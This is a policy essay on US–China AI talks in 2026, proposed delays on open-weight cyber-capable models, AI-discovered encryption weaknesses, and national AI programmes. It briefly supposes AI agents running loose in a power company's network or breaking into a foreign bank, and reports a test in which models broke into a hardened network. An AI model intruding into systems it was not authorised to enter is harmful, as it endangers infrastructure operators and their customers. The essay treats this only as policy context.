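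Each government also wants the lead. According to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks this would help China catch up. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before the first meeting, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. China gains customers and goodwill by publishing its models. Bessent complains that anyone can import a model that is "80%, 90% as powerful" as an American one and has no guardrails, but such a model may appeal to a government with little money for AI.

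### Three meetings in 2026

| Meeting | In writing | Said or reported | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing on AI in the American fact sheet | New talks on AI safety; a "protocol" on non-state actors | Yes, in one remark by Bessent |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, in separate national texts | What the channel might carry | Not in the AI passage of either text |
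| Shenzhen, November | No published text on AI is known | "Minimum guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions | No reported discussion |

The May meeting in Beijing came closest to the question of access. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors (Council on Foreign Relations, *Trump Wraps China Visit*). They also agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the reopening of the Chinese market to American poultry, but does not mention AI. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the meeting made the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic.

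A protocol that kept models from non-state actors would have required both governments to vet users and decide what to do about open weights. By September, American officials were proposing that each side warn the other after something went wrong.

Bessent and He met in New York on Sunday 20 September to prepare the September summit. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention an alert system. Stanciuc notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks on AI left out chip export controls.

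After the summit, both governments published statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two texts match almost word for word, and both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use the name, while the Chinese text kept "AI". The next exchange was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. These differences matter little for a dialogue, but a rule on access would depend on both sides reading its definitions the same way.

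Neither passage defined "incident". It was also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). A week after the announcement, Bessent told Axios that he "plans to propose" a notification process and that he thought Beijing would agree. Most likely, the leaders had agreed that a channel should exist, but officials still had to work out how to use it.

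On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place.

Which officials hold the talks may also matter. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted the New York talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Trade negotiators can exchange concessions, which would help with a rule on access, but they would not be the ones to recognise a runaway agent in a power company's network. The two militaries are preparing a separate memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

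Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump telling NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition". He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Bessent described a second understanding the next day on CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Both may or may not cover an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network, because governments usually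 treat such break-ins as espionage. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

In the same interview, Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. In May he had wanted a protocol with Beijing to keep such attackers from getting models. Trump and Xi were due to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

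### Why a channel is easier to agree on than an access rule

Some observers have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took about twelve hours to receive and decode a message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his reports home by commercial telegram, which a messenger collected by bicycle. Both governments saw that slow communication could lead to a war neither wanted, and they agreed on a direct link in June 1963.

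The link did not require either side to give up a weapon, open a factory to inspection or tell the truth. In the terms of the earlier game, the cost of taking part, *c*, was small, and a state gained no market by staying silent, so *g* was zero. An agreement needs almost no trust under those conditions. An access rule raises *c* for both governments, because each must restrain companies that want to sell, without knowing whether the other is doing the same.

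The Cold War powers added obligations slowly. They used the hotline in earnest in 1967, when President Johnson told Moscow that American warplanes heading towards the fighting in the Middle East were going to help a damaged American ship. They did not agree until 1971 on what each had to report, which included any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, their nearest equivalent to an access rule, opened for signature in 1968, five years after the hotline agreement. That gap was about twelve times as long as either control window of 2026.

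An AI channel would also carry messages that are harder to believe. When a missile-warning radar gives a false alarm, both sides can see that no missile arrives. But if American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, Washington would call it an accident whether or not its spies had sent them. A warning would be more convincing if it came before the bank noticed and included the agents' network addresses and a record of their actions, but that record might reveal a security flaw that the NSA wanted to keep for its own use.

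Chinese officials have not always answered existing hotlines. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI would help only if officials on both sides were allowed to answer quickly.

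Even a quiet channel could have some value. Chow reports that former American officials see AI safety talks as a way to learn about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a good reason to attend, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to say little. If both sides used the channel, they could also tell each other about matters that directly affect access, such as the theft of a closed model's weights or the planned release of an unusually capable open-weight model.

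### A narrow deal on weights

Neither government is known to have proposed matching limits on publishing weights. The elements of a workable deal exist, however, and the strongest version would delay publication rather than ban it. Each government would require its developers to test any new open-weight model for hacking ability. If the model exceeded an agreed threshold, the developer would have to wait 90 days before publishing the weights. In the meantime, it could sell supervised online access, with safeguards on public use and fewer restrictions for vetted defenders. The obligation would end once comparable weights were public.

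This rule would lengthen the two-week delay that Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3, and each government could easily check that the other was keeping it.

The table shows the estimated effect of a longer wait at the patching rate assumed earlier. If Z.ai had waited 90 days, it would have released GLM-5.3's weights around 12 November.

| Defenders | Share protected with the two-week delay | Share protected with 90 days |
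|---|---|---|
| First round of Glasswing, from 7 April | 66% | 81% |
| Second round of Glasswing, from 2 June | 48% | 71% |
| Chinese defenders relying on GLM-5.3, from 14 August | 10% | 50% |

Chinese defenders would gain the most from a delay, because they were not in Glasswing and had to wait for a Chinese model. Their estimated gain is somewhat too high, since Glasswing's patches protect them too. But the gain still gives Beijing a reason to want a delay, even if it has no interest in helping Washington.

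The two governments could adopt the rule without a treaty. Each could announce its own waiting period and keep it for as long as the other did, much like the parallel action MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. Either could then withdraw quickly if the other cheated.

A narrow cyber agreement between the two countries has worked for a time before. In September 2015, after the United States had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, and it set up a hotline for disputes. Commercial hacking from China fell for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. An agreement on publication dates would be easier to verify than one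 that depends on the purpose of a hack.

### Objections in each capital

The main objection in Washington would be that the bargain gives the Chinese government a longer head start. Its intelligence services could probably use a new Chinese model during the 90 days, while American agencies would have no weights to examine. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also required companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the government within two days, so the flaws Chinese defenders find could help Chinese spies before anyone has installed a patch.

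The spies presumably already have early access, but a longer wait would extend it. The deal could reduce this problem by giving the other side's testers online access, as the British and American institutes had when they tested Kimi K3. Beijing would ask for the same access to American models, and Washington might refuse.

The administration also dislikes international rules in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Parallel national rules might satisfy him because they create no international body, but they would still be regulation, which Trump has promised to block.

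The obvious objection in Beijing is that the deal looks equal but would bind mostly Chinese companies. The strongest American models are closed, and American open-weight models lag behind Chinese ones, so the American open-weight models would rarely reach the threshold first. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed model when Moonshot released its weights. A 90-day wait would have put it 154 days behind, and fewer foreign companies might have wanted it.

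Online sales during the wait would not fully compensate a company that lacks the computing power to serve all its customers, as Moonshot did in July. American chip controls therefore make publishing weights more attractive to Chinese developers. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened those controls again and restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres.

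Washington could offer more chips in return for the delay. But more chips would also help Chinese developers train stronger models sooner, which could cancel out the time gained. Licences to rent computing power only for running models for customers would carry less of this risk, though an inspector would have to confirm that nobody used it for training. China may not value the offer highly. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, even though they can buy them under licence, because they are trying to build their own.

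Both governments have thus shown more interest in being warned about dangerous models than in giving something up to delay them. A serious attack with an open-weight model could change this, especially if it hit both countries.

### China's cooperation organisation

China offers other countries a different bargain. In June, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation and said Beijing was "accelerating" its establishment. The government proposed the organisation in 2025 as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Stan reports that China combines this offer of membership with cheap or free models.

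Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) set out the argument behind it in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. They argue that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. They want a UN-centred system in which developing countries have a fair share of the technology and the decisions. A year later, China proposed licensing AI exports, which fits this argument poorly.

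Freely available model weights would give a Kenyan bank a tool that no American official could switch off. But the bank would need hardware and skilled staff to use it, and anyone attacking the bank could use the same tool. The organisation's purpose also conflicts with restricting access, because it would attract members by promising them more AI.

The organisation could still make a delay easier for Beijing to accept. During the 90 days, it could run new Chinese models on shared servers and give vetted hospitals, banks and utilities in member countries free access. China would keep much of the goodwill it now earns by publishing weights, and these defenders could start fixing flaws in their systems before attackers got the models. The members would depend on Beijing during that period, and Chinese officials might learn about unpatched flaws in members' systems from the server logs. Letting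 the members choose the operator together would reduce this risk. China would also have to find the computing power, and its companies already have too little.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The first Global Dialogue was scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva.

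Neither body can decide who may use a model. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, and its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so they may assess evidence but not tell governments what to do. The panel could still publish estimates of how quickly hacking ability spreads to open-weight models. Either government would find it harder to dismiss an estimate from a panel with Chinese and American members than one from the British institute or Anthropic.

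The UN's older work on cybersecurity is more relevant. In 2015 member states accepted a set of voluntary norms, including one on preventing the spread of malicious hacking tools and techniques. A new permanent forum on cybersecurity, due to begin work in 2026, could discuss whether that norm covers the weights of a cyber-capable model. The forum works by consensus, so it could not overrule a state that publishes such models. UN members also maintain a directory of officials to contact during a cyber incident. Third countries could use it for AI incidents that they would not learn about through the American-Chinese channel.

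Only the Security Council can bind every country. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to adopt laws and export controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The United States and China both voted for it. Bessent's protocol from May had a similar aim. A resolution on cyber-capable models could likewise keep them from non-state actors without restricting either government's own hackers.

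Compliance with UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has been uneven, partly because each state decides what controls are "appropriate". A similar resolution on cyber-capable models would face the added problem that they are harder to define than nuclear weapons. If a third country caught up with the United States and China, the Council could extend the waiting period for open weights to that country, but those two would have to agree on the terms first, because each has a veto.

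## What uneven access does to security

By early December 2026, neither the talks among allies nor those between Washington and Beijing had produced a common rule on access. Each government and developer still decides for itself. Critics call the result fragmentation, a word that covers four different problems, and much of the harm people attribute to them is still a prediction.

| Part of fragmentation | What it means | Harm observed so far | Harm predicted |
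|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal defence | Some defenders can use the best models and others can't | Foreign users lost two models in June; no breach is publicly linked to the loss | Attackers concentrate on weakly defended organisations and countries |
| Unequal knowledge of flaws | Some governments and companies learn of a weakness before others | Confusing warnings and market losses in December | Those who learn late repair the wrong systems first |
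| Incompatible rules | One country requires what another ignores or forbids | China penalised a company that reported a flaw abroad first | Companies stop sharing tools and findings across borders |
| Duplicated models | States pay to build what others already have | Heavy spending that leaves most programmes dependent on foreign suppliers | Basic security loses money to model training |

### Stronger attackers and unprepared defenders

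Many organisations were badly defended before anyone had a cyber-capable model. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. The paper cites British government figures showing that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Forty per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

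This neglect used to be fairly safe, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Suppose a criminal has a 5 per cent chance of extorting $20,000 from a dental practice, so an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. The attack isn't worthwhile if it takes $3,000 of an expert's time, but it becomes worthwhile if a model can do the work for $200.

In August 2025, Murphy and Stone predicted that most of these organisations would invest in defence only after suffering serious damage, partly because customers bear much of the cost of a breach. The British cyber agency later reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which exploited familiar weaknesses. This is consistent with the prediction.

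Woodward and Rogoyski apply the same idea to countries, arguing that a state is on the trailing edge if its adversaries have the strongest models and its own defenders do not, because of price, a lack of hardware or another state's export order. Access alone would not help a company that takes months to install a patch. Britain has had better access than any other ally, but about two thirds of its businesses had no policy of installing patches within two weeks.

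Unequal access matters more to banks, grid operators and software makers that can act quickly on what a model finds. If they gained access four months into a 6.5-month control window, they would protect 44 per cent of systems instead of 78 per cent, at the patching rate assumed earlier.

One country's weak defences can also harm others. In November 2023 a ransomware attack on the New York unit of ICBC, China's largest bank, disrupted trading in US government bonds. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 report by the International Monetary Fund, which found that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017 and warned that attacks on financial institutions could threaten financial stability. Those losses came before the current AI models, so they show how exposed the financial system is but not how much AI has added to the risk.

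Chatham House notes that Anthropic reportedly agreed in mid-May to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. By then, American banks in Project Glasswing had been able to use Mythos Preview for about five weeks. A briefing can help regulators prepare, but it does not let a Brazilian bank use the model to test its own network.

### The December 2026 encryption disclosures

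The clearest case of unequal knowledge was in mathematics. Much internet encryption relies on problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant but may need an impractical amount of time to recover them from the result. If someone finds a shortcut, every product that relies on the same problem becomes weaker at once. Governments were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different problems chosen to resist future quantum computers.

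In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of their discoveries. They said the findings did not affect the American post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

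According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the NSA and the American testing centre CAISI since the summer. The companies reported unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption, and believed they could plausibly break it with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether they all did.

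*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Neither government has said when Britain was told. The public heard on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, backed the call for faster upgrades, but their support does not show how much each knew.

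EU governments seem to have known less. Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026) reports that Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, called for stronger encryption after the NSA had done so. It is unclear whether Washington had briefed the BSI. On 4 December the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, citing Politico, reported that EU countries worried that the United States was not giving them full information. Their officials had to reassure the public without reliable facts. No public evidence shows that Washington warned Beijing, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the research.

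### The case for secrecy and its costs

Secrecy is easier to justify here than for an ordinary software flaw. A software maker can issue one patch to all its customers, but replacing a form of encryption means changing every server, card reader and phone that uses it. This can take years, and a published method would help attackers throughout. Defenders can also protect themselves without understanding the weakness, because the post-quantum standards are public. Martin quotes the British agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that about 70 per cent of the country's internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

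An organisation with a limited budget has to decide what to replace first. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA guidance told operators of the most sensitive American networks to remove several encryption methods widely used by websites and cryptocurrencies. The guidance did not say that any of these methods was broken. A bank in Lisbon could not tell from it whether to replace the encryption on its website or its payment cards first.

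The companies that made the discoveries plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain still gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Two young software companies can move faster than a hospital with old equipment, but outsiders can't tell how much of the difference in timing is due to what the companies know.

Secrecy also cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later, so each month of delay may expose another month of messages. The agency also breaks foreign codes, so other governments have reason to doubt that it keeps details secret only to protect them.

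Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument against pausing the research, but it weakens the case for keeping the results secret for long, because secrecy delays adversaries less if they are close behind.

So far, the visible harm has come from partial disclosure. The NSA called recent discoveries by AI firms a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026), and on the same day joined a statement that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, since a serious weakness may take years to exploit. But Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on the newer standards two days earlier, so outside experts struggled to tell which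 discovery the agencies meant. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

### Disclosure laws and databases

Governments also learn of ordinary software flaws at different times, because their laws differ.

| | Duty to tell the government | First deadline | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
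| China | Makers must report flaws in their products | 48 hours | Finders may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker |
| European Union | From 11 September 2026, makers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting | 24 hours | National response teams and ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, receive the reports |
| United States | No general duty for private companies | None | Agencies decide among themselves whether to disclose flaws the government finds |

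In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used free logging tool, and told its maintainers at the US-based Apache Software Foundation. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months for not promptly reporting the flaw to the ministry too. The following year, Microsoft suggested that China's reporting rule probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. The timing fits but does not prove that any particular report reached the hackers.

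The European rule creates a similar risk. While the EU was drafting it, dozens of security experts warned that a government collection of unpatched flaws would attract spies. The risk is smaller than in China because the rule covers only flaws that attackers are already using, whereas a Chinese company that used a cyber-capable model to find a hundred new flaws in its products would have to report them all.

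Defenders also need common names for flaws. The CVE system, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, depends on a contract funded by the US government. Washington extended that contract in April 2025, just before it would have lapsed. ENISA opened a European database the next month. EU law already required one, but the near-lapse of the CVE contract showed why a second was useful.

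China's national database of software flaws is linked to its intelligence ministry. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the database usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart, but was slower with some that Chinese hackers were exploiting. A hospital that relied on it could have received most warnings early but missed the most urgent ones. Separate databases can also number the same flaw differently, so a scanner that reads only one of them could fail to match a flaw reported under another's number. The European database avoids this by listing CVE numbers beside its own.

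### Rules that conflict across borders

Suppose a European bank has security staff in Frankfurt, New York and Shanghai. The June export-control order would have let its American staff use Fable, but not its German staff. If an engineer in Shanghai found an unpublished flaw in a supplier's software, the Chinese rule, read literally, would let the engineer tell the supplier but not colleagues in Frankfurt. The bank could follow every rule and still leave staff without a tool or warning they needed.

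There is little evidence that conflicts between sets of rules cause harm. The worldwide shutdown in June followed one country's order and one company's lack of nationality checks, not a conflict of this kind. The harm is more likely to appear gradually, as companies repeat checks or avoid sharing information.

Secret rules make international alignment harder. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. RUSI says that, without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate alone with governments and is in a weak position to refuse their demands.

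The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they cause wider friction. The group could build on a US-EU commitment to pursue mutual recognition in cybersecurity, under which each side accepts some of the other's approvals. If the two sides extended this to access schemes, a German grid operator vetted in Berlin would not need a second check in Washington. They would first have to agree on what the check must cover.

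### What sovereign AI programmes buy

A government that fears losing access has a reason to build its own version of what it could otherwise buy, as Europe did with Galileo. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) links the June shutdown to Europe's growing desire for AI sovereignty. But many sovereign AI programmes began before the shutdown, which strengthened an existing trend. RUSI notes that Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February 2026, and the United Arab Emirates has been investing heavily since 2024.

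Woodward and Rogoyski compiled the following figures.

| Programme | Cost and scale | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024; its own Falcon models | American chips and export conditions; limits on cooperation with China |
| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion planned, for 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American rules on the technology |
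| European Union | €200 billion sought; four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips |
| Britain | £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 | American developers for the best models |

The EU's planned sites would together hold at most about 500,000 chips. One American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has some 550,000.

Woodward and Rogoyski also cite the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in April 2026. About 70 per cent of the projects it tracks involve at least one foreign partner, most often American. The index concludes that national data centres mostly shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. For example, a government that leaves an American cloud service may still need American chips.

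Capabilities become much cheaper to reproduce as they age. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that took $80 million of computing to train would take roughly $10 million two years later. Such a model can sort security logs and help decide which patches to install first, but by then attackers may have a stronger one.

Some of this spending does more than duplicate work done abroad. India's government supports models trained on Indian languages for use in health and education, needs that foreign developers may neglect. The case for these programmes as cyber defence is weaker, because figures on spending and chips do not show whether the programmes have prevented any attacks.

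### A layered strategy for dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states without a leading developer should not try to train frontier models. They recommend several cheaper layers of protection:

- Governments negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria and advance consultation.
- Domestic data centres run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
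- Important organisations use at least two suppliers, keep the weights of an open model and regularly practise switching to it.
- Neighbouring countries share larger computing facilities.
- Each country trains people to test and operate models, and keeps paying for patching, secure passwords and monitoring.

Stored weights are of little use without hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a small country might need the shared facilities even for its fallback.

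A country that followed this plan would have less need for a promise that Washington will not cut it off. In the earlier example of a foreign utility, a sudden cut-off caused a loss of 20. If the yearly chance of a cut-off were 10 per cent, a perfect guarantee against it would be worth 2 a year. A well-rehearsed fallback that reduced the loss to 5 would lower the guarantee's value to 0.5 a year.

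The country would still want early access to new closed models, because its fallback would be months behind them. Woodward and Rogoyski call such a capability "a floor, not parity". The country could also bargain from a better position, since it could manage without access if refused.

However, the strategy would make limits on open-weight models less attractive to dependent states. If the United States and China adopted a 90-day delay before publication, the open models a dependent state would fall back on could be up to three months older. That state might support the delay only if its own vetted defenders could use the new models in the meantime. The strategy therefore reduces demand for guarantees of continued access, but not demand for early access.

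### The advantages of several suppliers

In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Two years later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla and others warned in a joint statement that concentrating AI capability in a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Several signatories benefit commercially from open models, but the CrowdStrike outage supports their general point.

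One model can also find flaws that another misses. If two models each miss one dangerous flaw in ten, and their errors are independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. Two versions of the same underlying model would do less well, because they would tend to miss the same flaws. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Counting national models can therefore exaggerate how much variety defenders have.

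Separate institutions offer a similar benefit. The British AI Security Institute can provide a second opinion on an American model, and the European vulnerability database could keep working if the US government stopped funding the CVE program. These are good reasons to have more than one tester and more than one database, but they do not justify secret criteria or a ban on telling foreign colleagues about a flaw.

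Uneven access to models also explains few of the breaches seen so far. Woodward and Rogoyski find that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and that AI-run campaigns have exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. For a country with little money, they argue, a pound spent on basic security almost certainly buys more protection than a pound spent on training a model, and no foreign government can withdraw that protection.

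They reached this conclusion in August 2026. In December, the British institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened network with no planted weakness. If attackers obtain open-weight models that can do the same, basic security will still stop many attacks, but defenders without a comparable model will be at a greater disadvantage.
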